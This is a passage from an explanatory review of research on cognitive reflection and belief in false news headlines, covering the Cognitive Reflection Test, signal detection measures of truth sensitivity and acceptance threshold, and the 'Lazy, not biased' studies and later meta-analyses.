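# Analytic thinking and susceptibility to deception and misinformation

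## What is analytic thinking, and how is being fooled measured?

Analytic thinking is effortful reasoning that checks a first, intuitive answer and can override it. The term also refers to a trait, since some people reason this way more readily than others. Psychologists have spent much of the past decade asking whether those people are harder to fool. Most of the studies use false news headlines, and the usual finding is that people who do well on a short test of reflection are also somewhat better at telling true headlines from false ones. Other studies use lies, scams, or meaningless sentences that sound deep. The value of these results depends on how well the studies measure how analytically a person thinks and how easily that person is fooled, and both are harder to measure than they seem.

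### Two types of thinking

The research rests on dual-process theory, the view that human thought comes in two kinds. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gave an example of each. Recognising your maths teacher as she walks into the classroom is immediate and effortless. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator takes concentration, motivation and a rule you were taught. Many researchers call the effortless kind System 1 and the effortful kind System 2.

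Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, gave up the names System 1 and System 2, although Stanovich had coined them, because they suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems. They write instead of Type 1 and Type 2 processes, which they define narrowly. A Type 1 process runs by itself and does not need working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they work on it. A Type 2 process does need working memory, and it lets people work through the consequences of a supposition while keeping it separate from what they actually believe. Evans and Stanovich treat the other popular contrasts (fast against slow, unconscious against conscious, biased against correct) as loose correlates. They consider it a fallacy that Type 1 processes always cause the errors and Type 2 processes always produce the right answers. Someone can think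 carefully about a question and still get it wrong, and someone who knows a subject well can dismiss an absurd claim about it immediately.

In their "default-interventionist" account, a Type 1 process quickly supplies a default answer, which Type 2 reasoning may correct but often doesn't. Psychologists describe people as "cognitive misers" because they avoid demanding mental work where they can, though some do so less than others. In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) applied this idea to false news, arguing that a made-up story seems true at first and that readers who believe it have not gone on to check.

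Some psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of process. They have long argued that a single kind, varying in degree, can explain the same data, and some recent evidence fits this view. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, gave 249 people 250 problems that required combining several uncertain cues, plus 16 choices between gambles. People with high scores on a reflection test chose more rationally, but the same computational model best fitted the choices of high and low scorers. The high scorers seemed to do the same thing more efficiently and consistently. None of the tasks had a tempting wrong answer built in, so the result leaves open whether checking helps when there is one. It does suggest that a high reflection score goes with handling information well in general, not only with a habit of double-checking.

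### The bat and the ball

The reflection test is nearly always some version of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Frederick introduced as a set of three short problems. The best known asks for the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball.

Most people think of 10 cents. Suppose that is right. The bat, at a dollar more, then costs $1.10, and the pair costs $1.20, which is 10 cents too much. To get the correct answer, call the price of the ball *x*, so that the price of the bat is *x* + 1.00:

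*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10

2*x* = 0.10

*x* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

Ten cents comes to mind because $1.10 splits easily into a dollar and ten cents, and the problem has just mentioned a dollar. That answer would be correct if the bat cost $1.00. People appear to skip the words "more than". *Adieu Bias* (2024), a training study with French speakers, illustrates the mistake with a park that holds 140 adults and children, with 100 more adults than children. If *x* is the number of children, the correct equation is 100 + 2*x* = 140, which gives 20 children. People seem to solve 100 + *x* = 140 instead, which gives 40.

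Frederick found evidence that people who answer 10 cents can do the algebra. He also asked about a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, with the banana costing 13 cents more than the bagel. This problem has the same structure and more awkward numbers (the bagel costs 12 cents), yet people got it wrong far less often, presumably because 37 and 13 don't suggest a ready answer, so people calculate. In respondents' margin notes, he found 10 cents crossed out next to 5 cents, and never the reverse, which fits this explanation. Those who had answered 10 cents also thought the original problem was easier. They guessed that 92% of people would solve it, while those who had answered 5 cents guessed 62%.

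The other two problems work the same way. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, 100 machines need five minutes to make 100 widgets, but many people say 100 minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covered half the lake on day 47, but many say day 24. Among Frederick's 3,428 respondents, most of them students, 33% got none of the three problems right and 17% got all three. The average number of correct answers ranged from 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to 0.57 at the University of Toledo.

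### What a CRT score measures

The gap between universities hints at why CRT scores are hard to interpret. Universities select for general ability, and a technical institute also selects for mathematics. Willingness to stop and check would raise a CRT score, but so would intelligence and ease with numbers.

Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, argued that the CRT measures miserly thinking, which intelligence tests miss, and does so by observing what people do instead of asking them to describe themselves. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In two studies, they used people's CRT answers to score reflection and numerical ability separately, and found that numerical ability accounted for the test's power to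 predict good decisions while reflection added nothing. *Slower is not always better* (2017), a study of response times, also gives miserliness only a limited role and emphasizes that some people fail because they lack the rule they need, however long they think. If the test mainly measured whether people paused, those who took longer should do clearly better, but Glöckner and Jekel, citing earlier work, report a correlation of only about 0.18 between time taken and accuracy.

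The most thorough attempt to settle whether the CRT is only a maths test is an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. The team behind *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) included Frederick and two researchers, Attali and Bar-Hillel, who had argued that it is. They gave 4,407 people an eight-item CRT and eight ordinary maths problems of similar difficulty from a graduate admissions exam, then compared how well each test predicted other measures. Scores on the two tests were strongly correlated (0.75), but the CRT was the better predictor of everything except numeracy. It explained 16% more of the variance in a set of beliefs (about evolution, religion, the paranormal and the profundity of meaningless sentences), 30% more in preferences about money and risk, and 38% more in performance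 on trick questions that involve little or no mathematics.

The team then told participants which answers they had got wrong and let them try again. Once people know that an answer is wrong, a habit of checking no longer gives them an advantage, so the revised score should behave more like a plain maths score. It did for numeracy, preferences and the trick questions, but not for beliefs, which the original and revised scores predicted about equally well. Meyer and colleagues report that this average hides differences between individual items. Another of their analyses, which statistically separates the reflective and mathematical parts of the CRT, does trace the link with beliefs to reflection, but it depends heavily on a correction for measurement error, as they acknowledge. The evidence is thus least consistent for beliefs, the outcome closest to falling for false news.

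On the second attempt, the average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. People who knew exactly where they had gone wrong still corrected fewer than a quarter of their errors. Frederick had written that catching the error amounts to solving the problem for the bat and ball, but it doesn't on the longer test, so a low score there must reflect a good deal besides failure to check.

The CRT seems to measure a real tendency to reflect, mixed with a large amount of ability, which complicates every correlation between CRT scores and resistance to deception. High scorers may spot more false headlines because they stop to think. They may also be better informed or quicker to see what a claim implies, in which case they would do just as well without pausing. To partly address this, many researchers add four non-numerical trick questions to the original three, as Pennycook and Rand did, and some control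 for numeracy or intelligence. Familiarity also affects scores, since the bat-and-ball problem is now famous and people who have seen it before do better. To show that reflection itself protects people, researchers need experiments that change how much people think, because no refinement of the test can show this.

### The headline task

Researchers usually measure being fooled by showing people a mix of true and false news headlines and asking which they believe. The first study in *Lazy, not biased*, which Pennycook and Rand ran online in January 2017 with about 800 Americans, is typical. They took 15 false headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes and 15 true ones from mainstream outlets such as National Public Radio and the *Washington Post*, and presented each as a Facebook post with a picture, a headline and the name of the source. In each set, five headlines suited Democrats, five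 suited Republicans and five were not political. To check this sorting, Pennycook and Rand had asked a separate group how favourable each political headline would be to either party if it were true. Participants in the main study rated each claim's accuracy on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate", and said whether they had seen the story before and whether they would consider sharing it.

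The field's most common measure is discernment, a person's average accuracy rating for true items minus their average rating for false ones. Someone who rates true headlines at 3.0 on average and false ones at 1.8 has a discernment of 1.2. Someone who rates every headline 3.0 has a discernment of zero, as does someone who rates every headline 1.0.

The task has limits. Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023), in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, point out that when a post names its source, a participant can judge the outlet without thinking about the claim. They used fact-checked statements by Argentine politicians to avoid this. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, objects that researchers tend to pick a few headlines, often arbitrarily, so nobody knows what larger body of news the results describe. He instead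 drew 80 items at random from a large collection of articles from Google News and three fact-checking sites. Half the headlines in a typical experiment are also false, a much higher share than most people encounter in the news, so a level of suspicion that suits the experiment might be excessive outside it.

### Telling true from false, and believing less of everything

A person may believe few false headlines because she is good at telling true from false, or because she believes very little in general. To separate these two explanations, researchers use signal detection theory, a mathematical framework that psychologists first developed to study perception.

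In the model Perez Santangelo and Solovey describe, each headline gives the reader an impression of how true it is. True headlines seem truer on average, but impressions vary, so they form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for false headlines and one further to the right for true headlines. The reader calls a headline "true" if the impression falls above a threshold. The distance between the curves and the position of the threshold can vary independently.

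Two proportions are enough to estimate both. A hit is a true headline that the reader calls true, and a false alarm is a false headline that the reader calls true. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% about −1. Then

truth sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

acceptance threshold: *c* = −[*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)] / 2

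Truth sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations. It is zero for a reader who cannot tell true from false at all. The acceptance threshold is zero when it is midway between the curves, negative for a reader who accepts claims readily, and positive for a suspicious one.

In an invented example, Reader A calls 80% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones true. Reader B calls 60% of the true headlines and 20% of the false ones true. The corresponding *z* values are 0.84 and −0.25 for Reader A, and 0.25 and −0.84 for Reader B.

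| | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | Overall accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Reader B | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.09 | +0.29 |

A and B are equally good at telling true headlines from false ones. B believes fewer false headlines because B is more suspicious of all headlines, and so also rejects 40% of the true ones, while A rejects 20%. A study that counted only belief in false headlines would make B seem twice as hard to fool as A.

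Discernment is accurate for this pair, because the gap between true and false is 40 percentage points for both. But it can be misleading when readers' scores are near the ends of the scale, where a given gap in percentages corresponds to a larger distance between the curves. A third, even more trusting reader who called 95% of true and 55% of false headlines true would have the same 40-point gap, but her *d′* would be higher, at about 1.52. The formulas don't work directly for scores of 0% or 100%, where *z* is infinite, so researchers have to adjust those scores slightly inwards. With 20 headlines in a category, the usual correction changes a score of zero to 2.5%.

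Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, complain that most of the literature reports plain accuracy and so mixes ability with suspicion. They cite a re-examination of one intervention that seemed to help people spot misinformation, where the apparent gain came from people calling more of everything false. Pooling 31 American experiments with 11,561 participants, they found an average accuracy of 68% and no overall lean towards "true" or "false". Individual studies leaned strongly one way or the other, though, so a threshold from a single study may say as much about its headlines or its instructions as about its participants. (Sultan and colleagues score the lean in the opposite direction, so that a positive number in their results means a readiness to say "true".)

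*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) found that people's acceptance threshold predicted their belief in false headlines more strongly than their truth sensitivity did. The study showed 274 American Democrats and Republicans 80 political headlines in plain text and asked whether each was true or false. Participants judged only 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones to be true. The researchers used each person's threshold and sensitivity scores on half of the headlines to predict belief in the false headlines in the other half.

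### When the threshold depends on the side

The same person may also apply different thresholds to different claims. Hubeny and colleagues define myside bias as a lower acceptance threshold for claims that suit one's own side than for claims that do not. They calculate *c* separately for each type of headline and take the difference. Suppose that a Republican treats pro-Republican headlines as reader A does and pro-Democrat headlines as reader B does. Her thresholds are −0.29 and +0.29, so her myside bias is about 0.59. Her truth sensitivity is 1.09 for both types, so she judges them equally well but needs more convincing before she believes a pro-Democrat headline. The average myside bias in their study was 0.66, so this invented Republican is close to an ordinary participant.

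Defining the bias as a shift in the threshold separates it from a difference in knowledge. If people knew more about their own party's affairs, they would be better at telling true from false news about that party, which would appear as a higher *d′* for that news. The definition does not explain why the threshold shifts. One explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people demand less evidence for welcome news because they enjoy having their beliefs confirmed and dislike having them threatened. Another is that people are using what they already believe, as anyone must. A person who has read many true stories about corruption in one party has some reason to find the next such story likely, and will accept it on thinner evidence without wishing it to be true. Both explanations predict a positive score on this measure.

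## What did the "lazy, not biased" studies find?

If people accept claims they like on weaker evidence, careful reasoning might correct that habit or strengthen it. Researchers defended both views after the 2016 American presidential election, during which fabricated stories about the candidates spread widely on Facebook. Pennycook and Rand tested the two views against each other in "Lazy, not biased" and concluded that a lack of reasoning explains susceptibility to partisan fake news better than motivated reasoning does.

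The Motivated System 2 reasoning account, associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, holds that people use deliberate reasoning to defend their side. On this account, people who reason well are better at finding reasons to accept stories they like and faults in stories they dislike, so the best reasoners should also be the most partisan. Kahan and others had reported this pattern in opinions on climate change and gun control. The opposing view, the classical reasoning account, is that people believe false news because they reason too little.

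The two accounts differ most clearly in the correlation they predict between CRT scores and belief in false headlines that favour the reader's own side. One false headline in the first study claimed that Hillary Clinton had been drunk on election night and had got physical with two of her senior staff. The Motivated System 2 reasoning account predicts that Trump supporters with high CRT scores will believe this more than those with low scores, while the classical account predicts that they will believe it less. The classical account also predicts that high scorers will have better discernment whichever party a headline favours.

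### The two headline studies

In Study 1, 802 people rated the 15 true and 15 false headlines and then took the seven-item CRT. Pennycook and Rand grouped participants by whom they would choose if they absolutely had to pick between Clinton and Trump. 483 participants chose Clinton and 317 chose Trump.

Study 2, run in the summer of 2017, was larger. Its 2,644 participants made up the control groups of five fact-checking experiments, and they rated 12 true and 12 false political headlines. The researchers had invited more than half of them because they had earlier said they were conservative, which made the two political sides roughly equal in size.

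The table shows how CRT scores correlated with accuracy ratings and with discernment. "Own side" means pro-Democrat headlines for Clinton supporters and pro-Republican headlines for Trump supporters.

| | False, own side | False, other side | True, own side | True, other side | Discernment, own side | Discernment, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Clinton supporters | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
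| Study 1, Trump supporters | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Study 2, Clinton supporters | −0.20 | −0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Study 2, Trump supporters | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The accounts make different predictions about the first column, where every correlation is negative. The weakest, −0.08 for Trump supporters in Study 1, is too small to distinguish from zero with 317 people. In Study 2, with 1,168 Trump supporters, the correlation was −0.14 and clearly different from zero. Neither study found the positive correlation that the Motivated System 2 reasoning account predicts.

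The correlations between CRT scores and ratings of true headlines were close to zero or slightly positive, so high scorers were not just more suspicious of all headlines. The pattern was similar for the non-political headlines in Study 1, where CRT scores correlated with discernment at 0.19 among Clinton supporters and 0.23 among Trump supporters.

Across all participants and headlines, the correlation between CRT scores and discernment was 0.27 in Study 1 and 0.22 in Study 2. It fell only slightly, to 0.22 and 0.19, when Pennycook and Rand controlled for age, gender, education and conservatism. In Study 1 it was still 0.24 after they removed the headlines each participant remembered seeing, so high scorers weren't simply recalling which stories had turned out to be true. This check does not rule out that they knew more about politics in general.

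These effects are modest, as Pennycook and Rand acknowledge, though typical for research on individual differences. If both measures follow a bell curve and you pick two participants at random, a correlation of 0.27 means that the one with the higher CRT score will also have better discernment about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a correlation of 0.22, the figure is about 57%.

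Both groups were also better, overall, at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suited their own side. Pennycook and Rand take this as evidence against motivated reasoning of any kind, since partisans who accepted congenial stories uncritically should have discerned worse among them. That conclusion is too strong, because a lower threshold for accepting congenial headlines raises belief in both true and false ones and can leave discernment unchanged. Participants did tend to rate false headlines as more accurate when they suited their own side. Pennycook and Rand suggest that the two sides may simply have had different prior beliefs about what was likely. The first column of the table is better evidence for their case, because it doesn't depend on discernment.

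In *A light reanalysis of Pennycook, G., and Rand, D. G. (2018)*, another researcher used the raw data from both studies to compute *d′*, a measure of truth sensitivity, for each participant. The original discernment scores could not be used to tell whether people had any ability to distinguish true stories from false ones, because they compared each person with the rest of the sample, which set the average at zero. More reflective participants, as measured by the CRT, were again better at telling true from false, but even those with the lowest CRT scores had a truth sensitivity well above zero, including for stories that went against their side. Most participants still rated at least one false story as accurate.

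### Which analyses came first

Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the results, which stops them from choosing whichever analysis favours their view. Pennycook and Rand preregistered the sample size for Study 1 and the correlations between CRT scores and accuracy ratings, which include the crucial test. Their one later change was to keep all four points of the accuracy scale instead of reducing it to a yes or no, and they report that the results are equivalent either way.

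Pennycook and Rand did not plan Study 1's analyses of discernment in advance, nor its controls for demographics and familiarity, nor its comparison between congenial and uncongenial headlines. They preregistered none of the Study 2 analyses reported here, because their original plans concerned the fact-checking experiments. But they reasonably describe Study 2 as confirmatory, because they applied the same analyses as in Study 1 to new people and so had little room to choose analyses based on their results. Study 3, which produced their most interesting result, was entirely post hoc.

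### Headline by headline

In Study 3, Pennycook and Rand tried to work out what reflective readers were noticing. They suspected it was implausibility. People who fabricate stories to spread on social media want attention above all, and many of their claims are outlandish. One false headline in Study 1 announced that a federal court in Pennsylvania had granted legal authority to remove Trump from office. A reader who stops to consider whether a court could do that has good reason to doubt the headline, even without knowing anything about the story.

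The researchers reused the ratings from the first two studies to calculate, for each political headline, the correlation between readers' CRT scores and their accuracy ratings. A negative correlation meant that people with higher CRT scores tended to believe the headline less, and a positive one meant that they tended to believe it more. They did this separately for Clinton and Trump supporters, which gave 88 correlations for the 22 false and 22 true headlines.

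To measure how plausible each headline was, Pennycook and Rand used ratings from the separate group of 195 people who had judged which party each headline favoured. These people had also rated how likely the headlines were to be true, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). Each person saw either only false headlines or only true ones. Pennycook and Rand averaged the ratings separately for Clinton and Trump supporters so that they could compare each side's correlations with that side's own plausibility ratings.

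High CRT scorers generally rated headlines below the midpoint of the plausibility scale as less accurate than low scorers did, and headlines above it as more accurate. A headline's plausibility correlated with the strength and direction of the CRT effect at 0.80 for Clinton supporters and 0.82 for Trump supporters, which is very high for psychological data.

Partisanship hardly mattered by comparison. Pennycook and Rand scored each headline from 1 (better for Democrats) to 5 (better for Republicans). If reasoning served partisanship, the CRT effect should have become more positive as headlines became friendlier to the reader's side. The correlation between the headline score and the CRT effect would then be negative for Clinton supporters and positive for Trump supporters. It was −0.16 for Clinton supporters. For Trump supporters its magnitude was 0.17, but it appears with a minus sign in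 the paper's text and without one in a figure caption. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

They repeated the test with a regression on the individual ratings, about 79,000 in all, which allows a more direct comparison. With plausibility rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the results come to

Clinton supporters: effect of CRT score on accuracy rating = −0.62 + 1.16 × plausibility

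Trump supporters: effect of CRT score on accuracy rating = −0.58 + 1.13 × plausibility

The effect is strongly negative for a completely implausible headline, reaches zero about halfway up the scale (at 0.53 for Clinton supporters and 0.51 for Trump supporters), and is positive above that. When Pennycook and Rand used partisanship in place of plausibility, the figure for Clinton supporters was −0.14 instead of 1.16, and was not statistically significant. The figure for Trump supporters was 0.27 instead of 1.13, and was significant. Both are in the direction that the Motivated System 2 reasoning account predicts, and the positive figure for Trump supporters suggests that the minus sign in the text is a misprint. So there may be some partisan pattern, at least among Trump supporters, but the effect of plausibility is about four times as large for them and more than eight times as large for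 Clinton supporters.

### How far the plausibility result goes

The correlations of about 0.8 are less conclusive than they look, because most of the false headlines were implausible and most of the true ones plausible. The first two studies had already shown that high scorers believed false headlines less and true ones slightly more. The CRT effect would therefore correlate with plausibility even if high scorers recognised the false stories by something else, such as the tone of the writing or the name of an obscure website under the picture.

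Separating these possibilities would require testing whether plausibility still mattered among the false headlines alone, or among the true ones alone. Pennycook and Rand instead split the headlines at the midpoint of the plausibility scale. The correlation between plausibility and the CRT effect was 0.65 among the implausible headlines and 0.30 among the plausible ones. The second correlation was not significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.086), which they attributed to a shortage of highly plausible headlines and too little data.

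That may be right. With 34 data points, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.58, so the true figure could be zero or nearly as high as the one for implausible headlines. The 44 headlines also seem to include only 31 different ones, because 13 of the 24 in Study 2 had already appeared in Study 1. The evidence that reflective people mark down implausible claims is therefore fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence that they give more credit to a claim the more plausible it is. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news* (Bryanov and Vziatysheva, 2021), a review of 26 articles, interprets the result more narrowly, as a sign that analytical people can use extreme implausibility to recognise fake news.

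It is also unclear whether high scorers use plausibility in a different way from low scorers. The study measured a headline's plausibility by how likely other people thought it was to be true, so the finding means only that high scorers' ratings lie further in the direction that people in general lean. Low scorers would produce the same pattern if they also judged by plausibility but less consistently, because inconsistent ratings drift towards the middle of the scale. Glöckner and Jekel's finding that high and low scorers use the same process, with different efficiency, fits this reading. To check that people who answered at random were not responsible for the main result, Pennycook and Rand scored the CRT by how many tempting wrong answers a person gave instead of how many right ones. This rules out participants who ignored the questions as the explanation, but not participants who tried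 and were less consistent.

### Plausible falsehoods

On either reading, CRT scores go with better discernment in these studies because plausibility was a good guide to truth in the materials, as Pennycook and Rand say in a footnote. They do not claim that reflective people rely on plausibility everywhere, and they cite research on logic puzzles in which high scorers were better at ignoring it. For example, if all mammals can walk and whales are mammals, it follows that whales can walk. The conclusion is absurd, but people with high CRT scores are more likely to accept that it follows from the premises.

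Unlike a logic puzzle, however, a headline doesn't contain everything needed to judge it. Someone who distrusts her first impression of the whale argument can check the steps, but without looking a headline up, she can only compare it with what she already knows. Suppose a false headline reports that a city council has raised parking charges by 5%. Nothing about it conflicts with what most people know about councils, so thinking harder gives them no reason to reject it.

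Reflection might even make a plausible false headline more believable. In the regression for Clinton supporters, a headline three quarters of the way up the plausibility scale has a CRT effect of about +0.25, which means that high scorers rate it as more accurate than low scorers do. The regression has no term for whether the headline is true. If plausibility is all that matters, reflection would make plausible headlines more believable whether or not they are true, and true but surprising ones less believable. The data contain too few plausible false headlines to test this. High scorers may also know more, which would help them catch some falsehoods that other people find plausible.

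Pennycook and Rand use a similar idea to explain why their results differ from Kahan's. They suggest that reflection helps when people know enough to judge a claim and may not help when they don't. Their example is climate science, where a lay person thinking hard does not consider the same things as a climate scientist. If so, analytic thinking protects people only on subjects they know enough about.

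Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021) came closest to a test with more plausible material in *Beyond "fake news"*. They observed that fake news is often blatantly implausible, which might leave partisans little room to argue themselves into believing it. They therefore added "hyperpartisan" headlines, which describe real events in a slanted or misleading way. According to one, Trump had said "stupid things" on Fox and prosecutors had used them against him within two hours. The interview was real, but the headline didn't report what he had said.

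They recruited 996 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 977 through Lucid, a survey service that matches the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. About half of each sample judged whether the headlines described real events "in an accurate and unbiased way". High CRT scorers accepted hyperpartisan headlines less often in most comparisons and did not accept them more often in any. But among Democrats judging hyperpartisan pro-Democrat headlines, the correlation between CRT score and acceptance was −0.04 on Mechanical Turk and −0.10 on Lucid, neither significant. For false pro-Democrat headlines, the same people's correlations were −0.36 and −0.21.

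In that group, reflection made much less difference when the misleading headlines were about real events, though it didn't backfire. This only partly answers the question about plausible falsehoods, because participants were asked specifically about bias, and a reader can recognize "stupid things" as loaded language without considering whether the event took place. A fabricated story in neutral wording doesn't contain that clue.

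### Sharing, and other limits

Pennycook and Rand also asked participants whether they would consider sharing each headline on social media. High CRT scorers were less willing to share false headlines, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.26 for political ones across both studies, but they were also less willing to share true ones. As a result, for pro-Republican headlines, CRT scores had almost no correlation with how well people discriminated between true and false headlines when deciding what to share. The highest correlation for any group and any type of headline was 0.12, less than half of the highest for belief. Reflective people seem to be more reluctant to share news of any kind, and only slightly more selective. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, a study of pandemic headlines, high scorers were again less willing to share both true and false items, though the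 link was stronger for false ones.

The order of the questions could have affected these answers. Participants judged whether a headline was accurate and then immediately said whether they would share it. Ross and colleagues point out that asking about accuracy first makes people much less willing to share false stories. In their own study, they asked one group about accuracy and another about sharing. Among Mechanical Turk participants, high scorers were still less willing to share false and hyperpartisan headlines, but among Lucid participants most of the correlations were weaker and many were not significant.

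Something similar may apply to belief. Kahan suggested to Pennycook and Rand that asking people directly about accuracy might make them more objective than usual, and Pennycook and Rand accept that this is possible. Nobody asks people scrolling through Facebook whether each post is true. They also see headlines mixed with other content, and much of the political news in their feeds already matches their views, whereas the experiments included equal amounts of news favoring each side.

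The participants in all three studies came from Mechanical Turk and were not representative of Americans. Pennycook and Rand argue that frequent internet users are the people most likely to come across false news, so a national sample might be less useful than it seems. This is a fair defence of the correlation with CRT scores, but it is weaker for the finding that Clinton supporters had somewhat better discernment overall than Trump supporters, because Trump supporters who do paid tasks online may be unlike other Trump supporters.

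The larger problem is that Pennycook and Rand did not make anyone think more or less. They compared people who already differed in their CRT scores, and they say further work must establish whether willingness to think is what goes with better discernment. Yet they conclude that people fall for fake news "because they fail to think", a causal claim that their correlations cannot establish.

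## Has the link between reflection and spotting fake news held up?

Pennycook and Rand's findings came from headlines that one team had chosen and people who did small paid tasks on one website. Other researchers have since tested whether reflective people also judge news better with different headlines, participants or types of claim. In American headline experiments they do, by a fair margin. The link also appears with full-length articles, and with claims about COVID-19 in 16 countries. But it almost disappeared in a large Argentine study of politicians' statements, and some of what looks like reflection may be knowledge.

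### Thirty-one experiments in one model

The best evidence is the meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues. They collected the raw data from earlier studies, instead of averaging published results as meta-analyses usually do, and fitted a single statistical model to 256,337 individual judgments of whether a headline was true or false. This let them estimate truth sensitivity and the acceptance threshold in the same way for every participant, even if the original researchers had reported only accuracy.

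They searched for published and unpublished work up to November 2022, and 31 experiments from 21 articles met their criteria. If an experiment tested a way of fighting misinformation, they used only its control group. They also left out participants who were asked whether they would share each headline, because they wanted judgments of truth alone.

People with higher CRT scores had better truth sensitivity (*d′*). The model estimates that *d′* is 0.66 higher (95% interval 0.52 to 0.81) for someone one standard deviation above the average CRT score than for someone one standard deviation below it. Since the average *d′* was 1.19, that puts the high scorer at 1.52 and the low scorer at 0.86. The high scorer's acceptance threshold is also higher, by 0.19.

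Converted into percentages for a typical participant and headline, the estimates come to roughly this:

| | *d′* | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low CRT score | 0.86 | 69% | 36% | 67% |
| High CRT score | 1.52 | 74% | 19% | 77% |

The conversion ignores how much people and headlines vary, so it slightly overestimates everyone's accuracy. It gives 72% for the average participant, but the actual figure was 68%.

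The estimate for CRT scores was larger than that for any other personal characteristic in the model. Older people scored 0.38 higher on truth sensitivity than younger people, and Democrats scored 0.42 higher than Republicans. Men and women did equally well. Truth sensitivity was similar for headlines about politics, COVID-19 and general health.

There are two reasons for some caution about the figure of 0.66. Eight of the 31 experiments had no CRT, and Sultan and colleagues gave participants in those experiments the average score, so the estimate rests on the other 23. The model also assumes that reflection helps equally with all headlines, though it allows some to be more believable than others. In Pennycook and Rand's data, the CRT effect varied greatly with a headline's plausibility, so the interval is probably too narrow for predicting the effect on a new kind of headline.

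An average difference between people may also be of little help in predicting how one person will judge one headline. Borukhson, Lorenz-Spreen and Ragni (2022), in *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?*, turned several theories into computer models and tested how well each predicted individual judgments. Their version of the classical reasoning account did better than their version of motivated reasoning. Most of the 3,794 participants came from Pennycook and Rand's own two studies, however, which weakens this support for the classical account. The classical model also uses the headline's truth or falsity as an input, which gives it an advantage over some of its rivals, as Borukhson and colleagues acknowledge. Because people judge most headlines correctly, a model with that information could predict their judgments fairly well without using CRT scores.

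### More accurate and more suspicious

In the table, the high scorer believes about half as many false headlines as the low scorer but only slightly more true ones. Both differences that Sultan and colleagues found contribute to this. With better truth sensitivity alone, the high scorer would accept about 11 percentage points more of the true headlines and 11 points fewer of the false ones. Her higher threshold makes her accept fewer headlines of both kinds, so she ends up accepting 5 points more of the true headlines and 17 points fewer of the false ones.

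In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, people with high CRT scores believed false pandemic headlines less, but CRT scores were unrelated to belief in true ones. Better truth sensitivity raises belief in true headlines and extra suspicion lowers it, so the two effects can cancel out, which helps to explain why this result is common.

According to Perez Santangelo and Solovey, *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* (Batailler, Brannon and colleagues) had already found both effects by reanalysing existing data. The distinction has since become the basis of a research programme. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that treats truth sensitivity, the overall threshold and myside bias as three separate factors in how people judge information. Analytic thinking is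 linked to the first two, but its link to myside bias is more disputed.

The extra suspicion does not necessarily help. When half the headlines are false, and believing a false one is as bad as rejecting a true one, the best threshold is midway between the two curves. Participants as a group were already almost exactly there, so raising the threshold further would make them reject about as many additional true headlines as false ones, or slightly more. The high scorers in the table are more accurate only because of their better truth sensitivity.

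### Education and familiarity

Education made almost no difference to truth sensitivity (estimate 0.07, interval 0.00 to 0.13), and more educated people were slightly more inclined to call headlines true. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where the meta-analysis was led, made a stronger claim in its press release *Educated but easily fooled?*, saying that people with more education are just as likely to fall for misinformation as people with less.

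The estimate does not quite support this. It compares people who have different levels of education but the same CRT score, age and political party. People with more education tend to have higher CRT scores, either because education makes them more reflective or because reflective people stay in education longer. The model attributes any benefit they get from being reflective to the CRT score, not to education. So the result means that a person's level of education adds little once her CRT score is known. Sultan and colleagues also had to reduce education to three levels (secondary, undergraduate and graduate), which do not distinguish between fields of study.

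Familiarity had a much stronger effect than either education or reflection, but it affected the threshold for calling a headline true. Participants were far more likely to call a headline true if they said they had seen it before, whether or not it was true (estimate 1.03, interval 0.67 to 1.34). With a shift of that size, a reader who accepts 20% of the false headlines that are new to her would accept about 57% of the familiar false ones. Familiarity had no clear effect on truth sensitivity.

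This result comes from only six experiments with 2,619 participants, and it relies on people's own reports of which headlines they had seen. Some may have called a headline familiar because it sounded true. Sultan and colleagues left out experiments that avoid this problem by showing people headlines in advance. They do cite such research, which has repeatedly found that exposure increases belief, including among people with high cognitive ability.

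### Headlines without sources, and whole articles

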